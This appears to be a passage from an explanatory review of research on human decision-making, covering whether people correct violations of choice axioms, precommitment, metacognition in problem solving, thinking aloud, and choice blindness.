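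Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that violations of axioms are often mistakes by the person's own standards. When people made their rules and choices agree, they usually changed the choices if the rule was an axiom and usually gave up the rule if it was the opposite of an axiom. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't show that violations in general are mistakes. People left nearly half of the clashes over independence as they were, which supports this caution. Some people may also have left clashes alone because they were tired. The share left alone was 31% at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last, though this difference could be chance.

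A follow-up with 500 people online, which tested only independence, was less favourable to the axiom. A quarter of participants accepted the opposite rule. Those who broke independence changed their lotteries to fit it in 31% of cases, and those who broke the opposite rule changed theirs to fit that rule equally often. For this axiom, people may have been following whichever rule was in front of them. People who did worse on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to change their lotteries to fit independence than to give it up (36% against 17%), while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. One would expect the opposite if reflective people were the ones who recognised independence as correct.

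### The same idea with retirement savings

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, studied choices that people might care about more than small lotteries. They asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement, with each outcome given as the amount they could spend each year from age 65. Students made the same choice in several forms. One showed an investment as a series of gambles, and another gave only the overall chance of each outcome. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 26% at first answered these two versions differently.

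The researchers then showed students both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. About half the time they did this with answers that already agreed, to find out how often people change their minds simply because someone asks. The returning students revised 46% of inconsistent answers but only 1.9% of consistent ones. By the end of the second session, their rate of inconsistency had fallen from 22% to 8%, and they committed 5% of possible transitivity violations, down from 38%.

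The comparison with consistent answers shows that people don't change their answers whenever someone asks about them. But they may have thought the experimenter wanted consistency, since the question pointed out that their two answers differed. Their own savings were also not at stake.

Benjamin and colleagues had split independence into six simpler rules, and the students came to follow all but one of them more closely. The exception was the rule that a choice should not depend on what could have happened but didn't, which is the part of independence Allais objected to. If someone with lottery B draws ticket 1, they could have drawn one of tickets 12 to 100 but didn't, and those tickets explain why the loss hurts more than it does with D. The students seem to have agreed with Savage about most of independence and with Allais about that rule.

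### Disagreement or oversight

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested whether Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had exaggerated the appeal of the axioms. That design included absurd rules, which may have made the sensible ones seem more attractive, and people who rejected a rule never got to reconsider their choices with it in mind. Herweg's group ran a new version with 237 people at the University of Bonn. They showed only sensible rules, called them "choice assistants", and had everyone review all the choices a rule applied to, whether or not those choices broke it. They tested transitivity and three other axioms, but not independence or irrelevant alternatives.

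Fewer people accepted the rules this time, 61% on average and 68% for transitivity. The researchers classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. By this standard, about 70% of the clear cases were intentional, and 73% for transitivity.

Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier results comes from whom the researchers counted. Herweg and colleagues counted people who turned a rule down, broke it and then changed nothing as having broken it intentionally. These people may have rejected the rule, but they may also have wanted to make their own choices, or not understood it. Only 29% of the intentional violations involved someone who changed their mind about the rule during the experiment. When Herweg and colleagues left out people who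 hadn't accepted a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of transitivity violations that counted as intentional fell from 73% to 43%. The true share could be anywhere in between, because leaving these people out ignores those who object to a rule from the start, while including them counts some indifferent people as objectors.

Herweg and colleagues also found a case in which people appear not to have seen what they were choosing. It concerns *dominance*, the rule that one should prefer a lottery that is at least as likely as another to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amount. Participants chose between two lotteries like these:

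| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lotteries X and Y both offer a 20% chance of €30, but X offers a 42% chance of €9 and Y only a 38% chance, so X is better. This is hard to see in the table, where the last column makes Y look tempting. About half the participants chose the worse lottery at least once. When another 112 people saw the same lotteries with each one's prizes listed in order, nobody did.

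The first group may simply have missed which lottery was better. Another possible explanation is that the list hid how much the other lottery would have paid on the same draw, and so removed any reason to fear regretting X. At the review stage, people who had accepted dominance at the start finally judged 87% of the clear cases to be mistakes, so most of them had probably just missed which lottery was better.

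In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only axioms for which people were reliably more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. This doesn't mean that people refused to revise for the other axioms. For example, they changed their choices in 79% of clashes with the rule that one should make the same choice each time one faces the same two lotteries, but there were only seven clashes with the opposite rule, too few for a useful comparison.

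The same researchers then ran an online experiment with 451 people that tested only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. People who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, while those who had accepted the opposite rule and broken it corrected 7%. The original laboratory figures, calculated in the same way, were 71% and 17%. The difference remained, but most people in the online experiment did not correct their violations. Half of the online participants had also accepted the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory, so many may not have been paying attention. Once again, people who had accepted the axiom were no better at following it than those who had not.

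Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct their violations of simple rules but not of complicated ones because they can't see the complicated violations even when someone points them out. This is plausible for rules that involve mixing lotteries, and it fits how much the students at Cornell revised their choices when the researchers broke independence into simpler parts. But it doesn't explain why the same students held on to the part about what might have happened, or why so many of Humphrey and Kruse's participants abandoned independence after reading an argument against it. Neither experiment required people to grasp an abstract formula. For Allais's lotteries, disagreement with independence seems to better explain why many people keep violating it.

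Violations of transitivity and of independence of irrelevant alternatives seem more often to be oversights, though this probably depends on the case. The Bonn experiment used lotteries in which avoiding regret can give a person a reason to violate transitivity. Without such a reason, people who notice that they prefer coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee can say little in favour of keeping all three preferences.

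### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Someone could revise every choice to fit a rule and become more consistent without choosing better, because they could end up consistently preferring things they don't enjoy. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested whether thinking about one's preferences improves them by an outside standard. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams whose rankings by trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* ranged from 1st to 44th. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and others wrote about something unrelated.

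The ratings of students who gave no reasons agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons. In a second experiment, students considered which psychology courses to take the following year. Those who had analysed their reasons were less likely to sign up for the courses that earlier students had rated highly.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation resembles the one Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave for mistaken reports about stockings. People asked why they like a jam find a reason that is easy to put into words, such as its chunkiness, and then adjust their opinion to match. The reason may have had little to do with how much they enjoyed the jam.

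Students arguably need not share the taste of experts. An experiment that Wilson and others published in 1993 used the students' own satisfaction instead. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who first analysed their reasons were much more likely to pick a humorous poster over an art print than those who just picked one. About three weeks later, they were also less happy with their choice.

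Later researchers tested the idea with other tasks. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found that basketball fans who analysed their reasons predicted the results of tournament games less accurately than fans who didn't. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. These studies support the effect, but neither repeated the jam experiment, which had only about 25 students in each group.

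McMackin and Slovic's result suggests why reflection helps in some of these experiments and does harm in others. People can use reasoning to estimate the length of the Amazon. They can also reason about a violation of transitivity, because everything that matters about it fits into one sentence. But they can't put most of what makes a jam good into words, so the reasons they give, whether or not they are true, leave out much of what matters.

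### Paying to limit one's later choices

The evidence so far comes from people whom an experimenter asked to reconsider their choices. People also act on their views about their own preferences without being asked, by limiting their future options. Economists call this *precommitment*. Unlike an ordinary purchase, it can reveal a second-order preference.

In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 customers opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group. Opening the account doesn't necessarily mean that customers distrusted their own desires, because locking up money also helps people refuse relatives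 who ask for a loan.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch studied a case without that problem in 2002. They let students on a business course set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for missing them. The students could have chosen the last day for all three and lost nothing, but about three quarters set earlier deadlines. The class got lower marks on average than another class with evenly spaced deadlines. The results suggest that the students knew they tended to put off work but underestimated how much.

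People may also accept such offers without thinking much about them. Mariana Carrera and colleagues reported in 2022 that many gym members took contracts that paid them only if they went often, and many took contracts that paid only if they went rarely. Those who accepted one kind were more likely to accept the other. Taking the first kind looks like a wish to be someone who exercises, but hardly anyone wants both more and less exercise, so at least some of the demand must come from confusion or from a wish to please the researchers.

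Evidence is better when people have to give something up to limit their own choices. Frank Schilbach's 2019 study of low-income workers in Chennai, India, found that more than half would give up money to receive payments that depended on staying sober. They expected to want a drink, and paid to make themselves less likely to act on that desire. This is close to what Harry Frankfurt meant by wanting to act on one desire rather than another, although someone who only foresaw the harm of drinking could make the same choice.

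In 2006, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Those who accepted would lose their deposits unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not. The account raised the price of smoking without reducing the craving. In Richard Jeffrey's example, abstaining while still preferring to smoke was the worst of the four outcomes, so the smokers who signed up presumably expected the craving to fade, or cared more about quitting than about how it would feel.

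## Monitoring one's own thinking while solving problems, from 1979

The students who reviewed their lottery choices were reconsidering decisions they had already made. People can also check their thinking as they work on a problem and change course before they reach an answer. In 1979 the American developmental psychologist John Flavell proposed this as a new area of research, calling it "metacognition", a term he had coined a few years earlier.

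Flavell was interested in how children monitor their own thinking, which they often do badly. In one of his studies, preschool and older children studied a set of items until they were sure they could recall all of them. The older children were usually right, but the preschoolers usually were not. Flavell distinguished between what people know about thinking, such as that long lists take longer to learn, and what they notice as they think, such as that they have stopped understanding a page.

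Noticing that a method is failing could explain how people solve kinds of problems they have never met. Someone who notices this will try another method instead of continuing with the same one, and they can notice it without knowing the right answer.

### Two levels

Most later research uses a framework that the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens developed for memory in *Metamemory* (1990). It divides thinking into an *object level*, which does the task, and a *meta level*, which contains a simplified model of the object level. In monitoring, information flows up and updates the model. In control, it flows down and starts, continues, changes or stops the work. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Someone who only speaks learns nothing about the other end, and control without monitoring likewise provides no information about the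 object level.

Their main example is a student preparing for an exam:

1. The student decides how well they need to know each item, allowing for what they will forget before the exam.
2. They estimate how hard each item will be to learn.
3. They study an item and judge how well they now know it.
4. If that falls short of the target, they choose a strategy from a mental "library", which holds estimates of how fast each strategy works for that kind of item, and study some more.
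5. When their judgment reaches the target, they stop.

People spend longer studying items they expect to be hard, as this stopping rule implies. But a student who followed the rule with an hour left would spend it on the hardest item and perhaps learn nothing. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) argued that the rule could not account for newer data. They proposed that people work on what is almost within their reach and continue for as long as they feel they are still learning. That seems a better model of problem solving too, since people who have not found the answer often can't tell how close they are to it.

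The judgments can be badly wrong. In an experiment that Nelson ran with Jacob Leonesio, college students studied each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test, but then recalled only 49%. This may be because an item someone has just studied is still in working memory, so it feels better learned than it is. Nelson and Narens reported early results suggesting that people judge more accurately after a short delay.

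Nelson and Narens accepted Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's argument that introspection distorts. They compared introspection to a telescope, which one can study to find out where it blurs. But they added that people act on their introspections, accurate or not. A student's mistaken feeling of knowing a word, for example, makes them stop studying it. So introspection could be essential to how people control their thinking and still be inaccurate. The framework does not settle whether it is essential, because information could also pass between the levels without the person's awareness.

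### One problem from start to finish

A chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the 62 squares that remain?

The task looks easy because 31 dominoes cover 62 squares, so a solver is likely to start laying them. Suppose ten attempts all leave two squares bare. The solver senses that they are no closer than they were after the second attempt, and realises that they could never tell whether they had tried every arrangement. They stop searching and ask whether the task is impossible. Answering that requires a different method, so they look for something the failed attempts have in common and see that the two bare squares are always the same colour.

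Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each and cannot cover the board. The solver may check that the corners match in colour, but can then stop, because no further attempt could change the answer.

Only part of this is monitoring. The solver monitors their own thinking when they notice that they have been doing the same thing for ten minutes. The bare squares' matching colour is a fact about the board, and the proof depends entirely on such facts. Noticing their lack of progress only gave the solver a reason to look for a proof, and they might also have spotted the colours by luck, or dropped the search out of boredom.

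### Why an answer feels right

People usually can't compare their answer with the correct one, so they base their confidence on other cues. An important one is *fluency*, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that fluency often goes with correct memories. A name that comes at once is more likely to be right than one that takes a minute. But in hurried reasoning, an answer can come easily because the person has overlooked part of the problem, and that ease makes it feel right.

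In a well-known example, people have to work out the price of a ball. They know that it would cost $1.10 to buy it together with a bat, and that the bat is a dollar more expensive. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x is 5 cents.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) that these people were monitoring their thinking to some extent. He cites experiments comparing questions that have a tempting wrong answer with versions that don't. People take longer over the tempting versions and feel less sure that they are right, so they seem to sense a risk of error even when they do not act on it.

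Thorstad thinks that not acting on it may even be reasonable. Calculation takes effort, and anyone who wanted to catch every wrong first answer would have to check all the right ones too. If a first answer has a chance p of being wrong, a mistake costs L and a check costs c, then checking is worthwhile only when

p × L > c

Someone who senses a 10% risk of a mistake that would lose them 5 units should put no more than 0.5 units into checking. Getting the price of an imaginary ball wrong has little consequence, so it justifies little checking. The question's numbers are also unusually misleading, as people make the mistake much less often with other numbers. This is a fair defence of the people who answered wrongly, though it does not show that they weighed the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake.

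Other feelings mislead people about their learning. According to Son and Hausman, many of the best ways to study feel harder than less effective ones. People who believe that intelligence is fixed tend to take difficulty as a sign that they are not learning, even when researchers have added the difficulty artificially.

Feelings of progress can be misleading too. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate how close they were to solving problems. People could tell when they were nearly done with step-by-step problems, such as those in standardised tests. They were much worse at this on *insight problems*, where solvers typically get stuck and then see the answer suddenly. Someone working on the chessboard may feel as lost a few seconds before noticing the colours as they did ten minutes earlier. Feeling stuck on such a problem is therefore a better reason to change method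 than to give up.

### What a further thought is worth

The rule for checking an answer is a special case of a general one. The value of a further step of thinking is the expected value of the best choice after taking it, minus the value of the best choice now, minus the cost of the step. In symbols,

V = E[max u(a | s)] − max u(a) − c

Here u(a) is how good option a seems now, u(a | s) is how good it will seem once the step has shown s, E is the average over what the step might show, and c is the step's cost. Decision theorists calculate the value of information, such as a medical test result, in the same way.

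Suppose a solver can use method A, which yields 5, or method B, which yields 8 or 0 with equal chance. B yields 4 on average, so without further thought the solver should use A. If a check would show whether B will yield 8, the solver can use B the half of the time that it will and A the other half, for an average of 6.5. The check is therefore worth doing if it reduces the payoff by less than 1.5.

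The check is worth this much because the choice is close. If B had a 95% chance of working, the solver would use it even without a check and get 7.6 on average. A check would raise that to 7.85, a gain of only 0.25.

The value also depends on how reliable the check is. Suppose the solver has only a hunch about B, which is favourable half the time. If the hunch is right 80% of the time, B is worth 6.4 after a favourable hunch. The average result is then 5.7, compared with 5 from always using A, so the hunch is worth 0.7. If the hunch is right 60% of the time, B is worth only 4.8 after a favourable hunch, and the solver should use A whatever the hunch. People can therefore judge their own thinking better than chance without gaining anything from it.

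### Deciding how to decide

Using the formula also takes thought, which can outweigh the gain. Suppose checking method B lowers the payoff by 1. The check is still worth doing, because it leaves a gain of 0.5. But if working this out lowers the payoff by another 0.6, the solver ends up with 6.5 − 1 − 0.6 = 4.9, and would have done better to use A without thinking. It seems they should first have considered whether to work it out, but that would have taken thought too, and so on without end.

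Thorstad gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement, who could first decide how to make that decision, and before that, how to choose a method. One response is to combine these levels into a single enormous problem, find the best solution mathematically, and call an action rational if that solution leads to it. Thorstad doubts that people with limited minds face such a problem. He also objects to judging actions by the thinking behind them. On that view, "10 cents" would be a rational answer for the price of the ball if it was sensible not to check it, although it is plainly a mistake.

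Another response, from the social theorist Jon Elster, is to stop at some level and do something good enough. Thorstad agrees that people should stop, but says that this claim needs an argument. People can also spend time deciding what counts as good enough.

Thorstad's own answer is to judge a strategy separately from the choice it leads to. Suppose a traveller decides to book the first hotel that costs under $150, is within five miles, has three stars and serves breakfast. They pass up an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and end up in one that barely qualifies. Thorstad holds that the strategy was rational, since comparing every hotel would have taken too long, but the booking was not, since a better room was available. He takes the time and effort of thinking into account only when judging the strategy.

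On this view, the person saving for retirement faces several separate questions, and can answer the one about money without first answering one about how to think. Each question has its own best answer, and for questions many levels up, that answer is usually to do nothing. People may not even face those questions, because they cannot think at that level. They seem to choose how to think largely through feelings, such as doubt, which take little effort.

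A drawback of Thorstad's answer is that it implies someone can do everything right in making a decision and still act irrationally. But the traveller would probably want to change the booking after learning about the better room, as one would expect if the booking had been a mistake. The answer is convincing as an account of what makes thinking rational, but it does not tell someone in the middle of a problem when to stop, and was not meant to. For that, people still need fairly reliable feelings and habits that take little effort to use.

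### How people learn which strategy to use

People probably learn from experience which strategy to use. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths proposed in 2017 that people learn to predict, from features of a problem, how well each strategy will do and how long it will take, and then choose the one with the best balance of the two. They tested this partly with two methods of sorting a list. One goes back and forth along the list swapping neighbours, which is quick if the list is nearly in order. The other sorts small groups and merges them, which is better for a long jumbled list. People who had practised both tended to choose the one that suited the list. Such learning weakens the regress, since people who know which method suits which problem don't have to calculate it each time.

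It does not explain where new strategies come from. Much of the evidence about that comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then put the others back on top of it. The fewest possible moves is therefore

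M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

or 7 moves for three disks and 63 for six.

In 1979 Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon published a record of one woman thinking aloud as she repeatedly solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and found better strategies. *Introspection in Problem Solving* (Jäkel and Schreiber, 2013) describes how Kurt VanLehn later searched this record for the moments when she learned something. He found that she sometimes set aside a rule that worked to try a new one, much as a scientist tests a hypothesis. She clearly stated a few of her discoveries, but most showed only as a pause or visible excitement.

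VanLehn also simulated students learning physics from worked examples. His program worked until it got stuck, repaired the problem and stored the repair. It reproduced many of the students' discoveries, but good students also tested their own knowledge for flaws, like programmers debugging their own code.

People can also discover a strategy without noticing. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, where the answer is just the first number. Most of the children began to answer too fast to have done the arithmetic, while still saying that they had added and subtracted. They had found the shortcut before they could report it. Harder discoveries may not happen this way, since this shortcut is simple.

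### Explaining one's moves

If monitoring improves problem solving, prompting people to do it should help them. Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith tested something close to this in 1962 with the Tower of Hanoi, where people practised on easy versions and then solved harder ones. It helps to know which peg the smallest disk should go to first, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. The 14 people who gave a reason for each move during practice later solved the hard versions in close to the fewest moves, and seem to have grasped at least part of the general principle. The 14 who gave no reasons did much worse.

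In 1995 Bernadette Berardi-Coletta and three colleagues asked people how they were deciding which disk to move and where to put it, and how they knew that a move was good. These people did better than control groups even when they kept their answers to themselves, so the benefit probably did not come from talking. Among those who spoke, the people who were asked these questions talked more about planning, mistakes and changes of strategy. *Effects of metacognitive thinking and knowledge acquisition in dyads* reports that people prompted to think about their thinking also did better on later puzzles, whether the new puzzles were like the old ones or not, and whether they had practised alone or in pairs.

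Explaining one's reasoning also helps with logic problems. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back, one must turn over A and 7, but most people leave out the 7. They do better on a concrete version but usually fail to transfer what they did to the abstract one. In a 1983 study by Dianne Berry, the rate of transfer was 90% among people who had explained their reasoning and 27% among those who had not.

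In 1989 Michelene Chi and her colleagues recorded physics students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples. About 40% of some students' remarks were about their own understanding. Students who later solved problems well did not necessarily make more of these remarks, but they more often said that they did not understand something. This could mean that good students monitor their understanding better, or only that they know enough to see what is missing. So in 1994 Chi's group had 14 eighth-graders explain each line of a text about blood circulation, and they learned more than 10 others who read it twice.

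Explaining their moves does help people solve problems, but it is less clear that introspection is the reason. Someone who says they moved a small disk "to free the big one" is talking about the disks rather than their own thinking. Even when asked how they know a move is good, people look back at the puzzle. People who explain also tend to think for longer. The experiments show that people do better when something makes them examine their method, but this could be because they notice something about their own thinking or because they look harder at the problem.

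### Thinking aloud and insight

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had predicted that merely saying one's thoughts aloud would not change them. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and a colleague combined 94 studies and found that, as predicted, thinking aloud made no difference to performance on average. Describing or explaining one's thoughts, however, was associated with better performance.

There are exceptions in both directions. One comes from matrix-reasoning tests, in which people work out the rules behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether talking helps with such tests. In 2010 Fox and Neil Charness reported two experiments in which older adults did better on a short version of Raven's Matrices while thinking aloud. They improved by 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations, or about 11 to 14 points on an IQ scale, though it would be odd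 to say that talking had made them more intelligent. Younger adults did not benefit. Perhaps speaking helped the older adults keep several rules in mind at once.

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They used insight problems such as this one: ten coins form a triangle, with rows of one, two, three and four, and the solver has to turn it upside down by moving only three. (The answer is to move the three corners.) They ran four experiments:

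- People stopped partway through and either described their strategies or did something unrelated. Those who described their strategies solved fewer problems.
- A second experiment gave the same result, and showed that the other group had not done better merely because the interruption gave them a rest.
- People who thought aloud throughout did worse on insight problems but not on other problems.
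- The harm remained when the experimenters encouraged people to consider other approaches.

Schooler and colleagues explained this by suggesting that a stuck solver needs an idea that is still in long-term memory, and that it comes to mind through processes nobody can report. They thought talking keeps the solver busy with ideas they can already put into words. Giving reasons seems to have misled the jam tasters in a similar way, and Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the surface*, note that describing a face can make people worse at recognising it.

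Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, suspected another reason why performance on the insight problems had suffered. At least two of the three insight problems in the key experiments were spatial, while the four other problems were mostly verbal. The researchers therefore gave 80 students 32 problems, eight each of spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial non-insight and verbal non-insight. Half of the students thought aloud.

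| Type of problem | Problems on which the talkers did worse |
|---|---|
| Spatial | 14 of 16 |
| Verbal | 3 of 16 |
| Insight | 9 of 16 |
| Non-insight | 8 of 16 |

Thinking aloud slightly hurt performance on spatial problems and had no particular effect on insight problems. Only three of the 32 problems showed a reliable difference when analyzed individually. Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg had also found no effect on one classic insight problem, in a comparison of 34 people who thought aloud with 18 who did not.

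These results are good evidence against the claim that thinking aloud interferes with insight as such. They bear much less on the first two experiments by Schooler and colleagues, in which people stopped and described their strategies. Describing strategies is closer to introspection than thinking aloud is, and it may well do more harm.

### When monitoring helps and when it interferes

Explaining also takes up working memory that the solver may need. Blech (2025), in *Can Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud Promote Performance at the Tower of Hanoi*, had 89 people solve the puzzle in silence, while thinking aloud, or while explaining each move. Those who explained took the fewest moves among people who knew the puzzle, but the most moves and the most time among novices. The effect of explaining differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount, but was not significant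 within either one. After solving the puzzle, people rated how well they knew it, so some may have called themselves novices because they had just done badly.

Gagné and Smith's beginners gained a great deal, but this result may be compatible with theirs because the studies measured different things. Gagné and Smith measured how people did on later, harder puzzles, while Blech counted moves made while people were still explaining. A novice who has to find a method and justify it at the same time may do worse at that moment and still learn more. Jäkel and Schreiber cite another Tower of Hanoi study, from 1986, in which explaining helped most early on, before the solution became routine.

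Monitoring therefore seems most useful when a person can put the relevant steps into words, has working memory to spare and has another method to try. It seems least useful when the important step is seeing or remembering something, or when skill has made the steps automatic. In the chessboard problem, someone who notices ten failures in a row has a good reason to stop laying dominoes, but describing how they lay them probably won't make the colours easier to notice.

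Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from programmes that teach children to plan, monitor and adjust their work. Eberhart, Schäfer and Bryce (2025), in *Are metacognition interventions in young children effective?*, combined 67 studies of preschool and elementary-school children. Children in the programmes did better than comparison groups by 0.48 standard deviations immediately afterwards and by 0.29 at a later follow-up. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child in a programme did better than about 68% of the comparison children at first and about 61% later.

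Lasting gains are encouraging, but the averages combine schoolwork with planning, motivation and the use of learning strategies, and many programmes also taught a school subject. The averages are good evidence that such programmes help children learn, but weaker evidence that children who monitor their thinking become better at solving kinds of problem that nobody has taught them.

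## Whether people know how they chose, 2005 to 2025

Someone working on a puzzle can sense that a method is failing without knowing why they chose it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson thought that people often guess at their reasons, but most of their evidence compared groups, so it could rarely show that any one person's explanation was wrong. In 2005 researchers at Lund University in Sweden used a card trick to do so.

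### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and handed over the face the person had just rejected. Most people picked it up, looked at it and explained why they had chosen it.

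People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly direct questions, explained the trick and let people pick out any photographs they thought the experimenter might have switched. Even with these included, people detected no more than 26% of the switches. They detected more when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds, but no more when the two faces were less alike. Before learning about the trick, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed such a switch.

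Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those given after a switch just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some explanations could not have been true, as when a person who had chosen a dark-haired woman was handed a picture of a blonde and said they loved blondes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 13% of the explanations for unnoticed switches mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had. Other explanations fitted only the original choice. One person holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Others, such as that she had a nice face, fitted both women.

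The group called the effect *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which researchers often cited but had not developed into a programme of experiments. Unlike the stocking experiment, the card trick can show that a particular person is mistaken, because anyone who explains a choice by a feature the chosen face did not have is certainly wrong.

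The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons for choices they did not make. It is weaker evidence about the reasons they give for choices they did make. People's explanations sounded much the same in both cases, which led the researchers to raise the possibility that invented explanations are the norm. The similarity doesn't establish this, because invented explanations could be rare and still sound like real ones.

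The trick also gave people good evidence for something false, because a moment after they pointed at one face, someone handed them a photograph of another as if it were the one they had chosen. To notice the switch, they had to remember the first face and compare it with the second. Choice blindness may therefore be mainly a failure to make this comparison, and someone could have known exactly why they liked the first face and still accepted the second. The researchers had no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches if asked to look for them.

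People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an outcome they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people did this confidently when they had reached the outcome through the wrong movement. This suggests that people keep track of a choice by remembering what they did as well as by checking what they got.

### How a switch changes later preferences

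Accepting the wrong photograph can also change what people prefer. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the trick with 40 people, then had them choose from all the pairs again without any switches. People chose the same face again 93.3% of the time when they had received and explained the face they really chose, but only 56.6% of the time when the experimenter had switched the photographs. For switches they never noticed, the figure was 43.8%, so they now chose the face they had first rejected more often than not. At the end they rated each face on its own, and gave the rejected faces an average of 5.2 out of 10 if the experimenter had passed them off as chosen and 4.6 if not.

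People may have come to like faces simply because they had looked at them for longer. To test this, the researchers put 20 more people through the trick and had another 20 hold some of the photographs for ten seconds, knowing which ones they had rejected. After holding a rejected face, people in the second group repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a switch in the first group. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that people's later choices changed because they believed they had chosen the face.

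The researchers' explanation is that people learn what they like partly by noticing what they have chosen, much as an observer would. Someone who is wrong about what they chose then has false evidence about themselves. People often repeated their ordinary choices, which suggests they had real preferences between the faces, although they may partly have remembered what they had said a few minutes earlier. The group had also found choice blindness on questions where people presumably had opinions. In a 2012 study of moral questions that Swedes were debating at the time, people detected only about half of the switches.

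These results complicate reflection on preferences, since a person who asks whether they want to keep a preference may have it only because they were mistaken about an earlier choice. But the 2013 experiment tested people only within a single session, and it is probably easier to change which of two strangers someone finds more attractive than whether they want to give up smoking.

### Three accounts of how people know their own minds

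Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people learn what they believe and want, and their accounts predict different kinds of mistakes.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in 2003 that the mind has a simple monitoring mechanism. On their model, wanting one's father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday means having a representation of that event in a store of desires. The mechanism copies the representation, adds "I desire that" to the front and puts the result in the store of beliefs. It works only on one's own mind. Nichols and Stich thought that people also have a separate ability to interpret themselves and others using theories.

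They therefore predicted that either ability could fail without the other, and argued that this does happen. Autistic people often do badly on tests of predicting what someone with a false belief will do, yet describe their own mental states in autobiographies. People with schizophrenia, they argued, reason well about other minds but sometimes fail to recognise their own actions. Alvin Goldman objected that copying a representation does not explain how the mechanism distinguishes a belief from a desire, or a strong desire from a weak one. The strength of a desire is important here because people explaining a choice often need to say how much something mattered to them.

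Gareth Evans had suggested in 1982 that people often don't need to look inside their minds to say what they think. To answer "Do you think there will be a third world war?", a person thinks about world affairs, just as they would to answer "Will there be a third world war?" In 2001 Richard Moran argued that a person who considers what they believe, want or intend usually makes up their mind on the spot, so their answer is true because they have just settled the question. On this account, people should be reliable about what they think now, though answering the question may change what they think. But this way of answering gives them no obvious way to find out why they made an earlier choice, since thinking about a face does not tell them how they came to prefer it.

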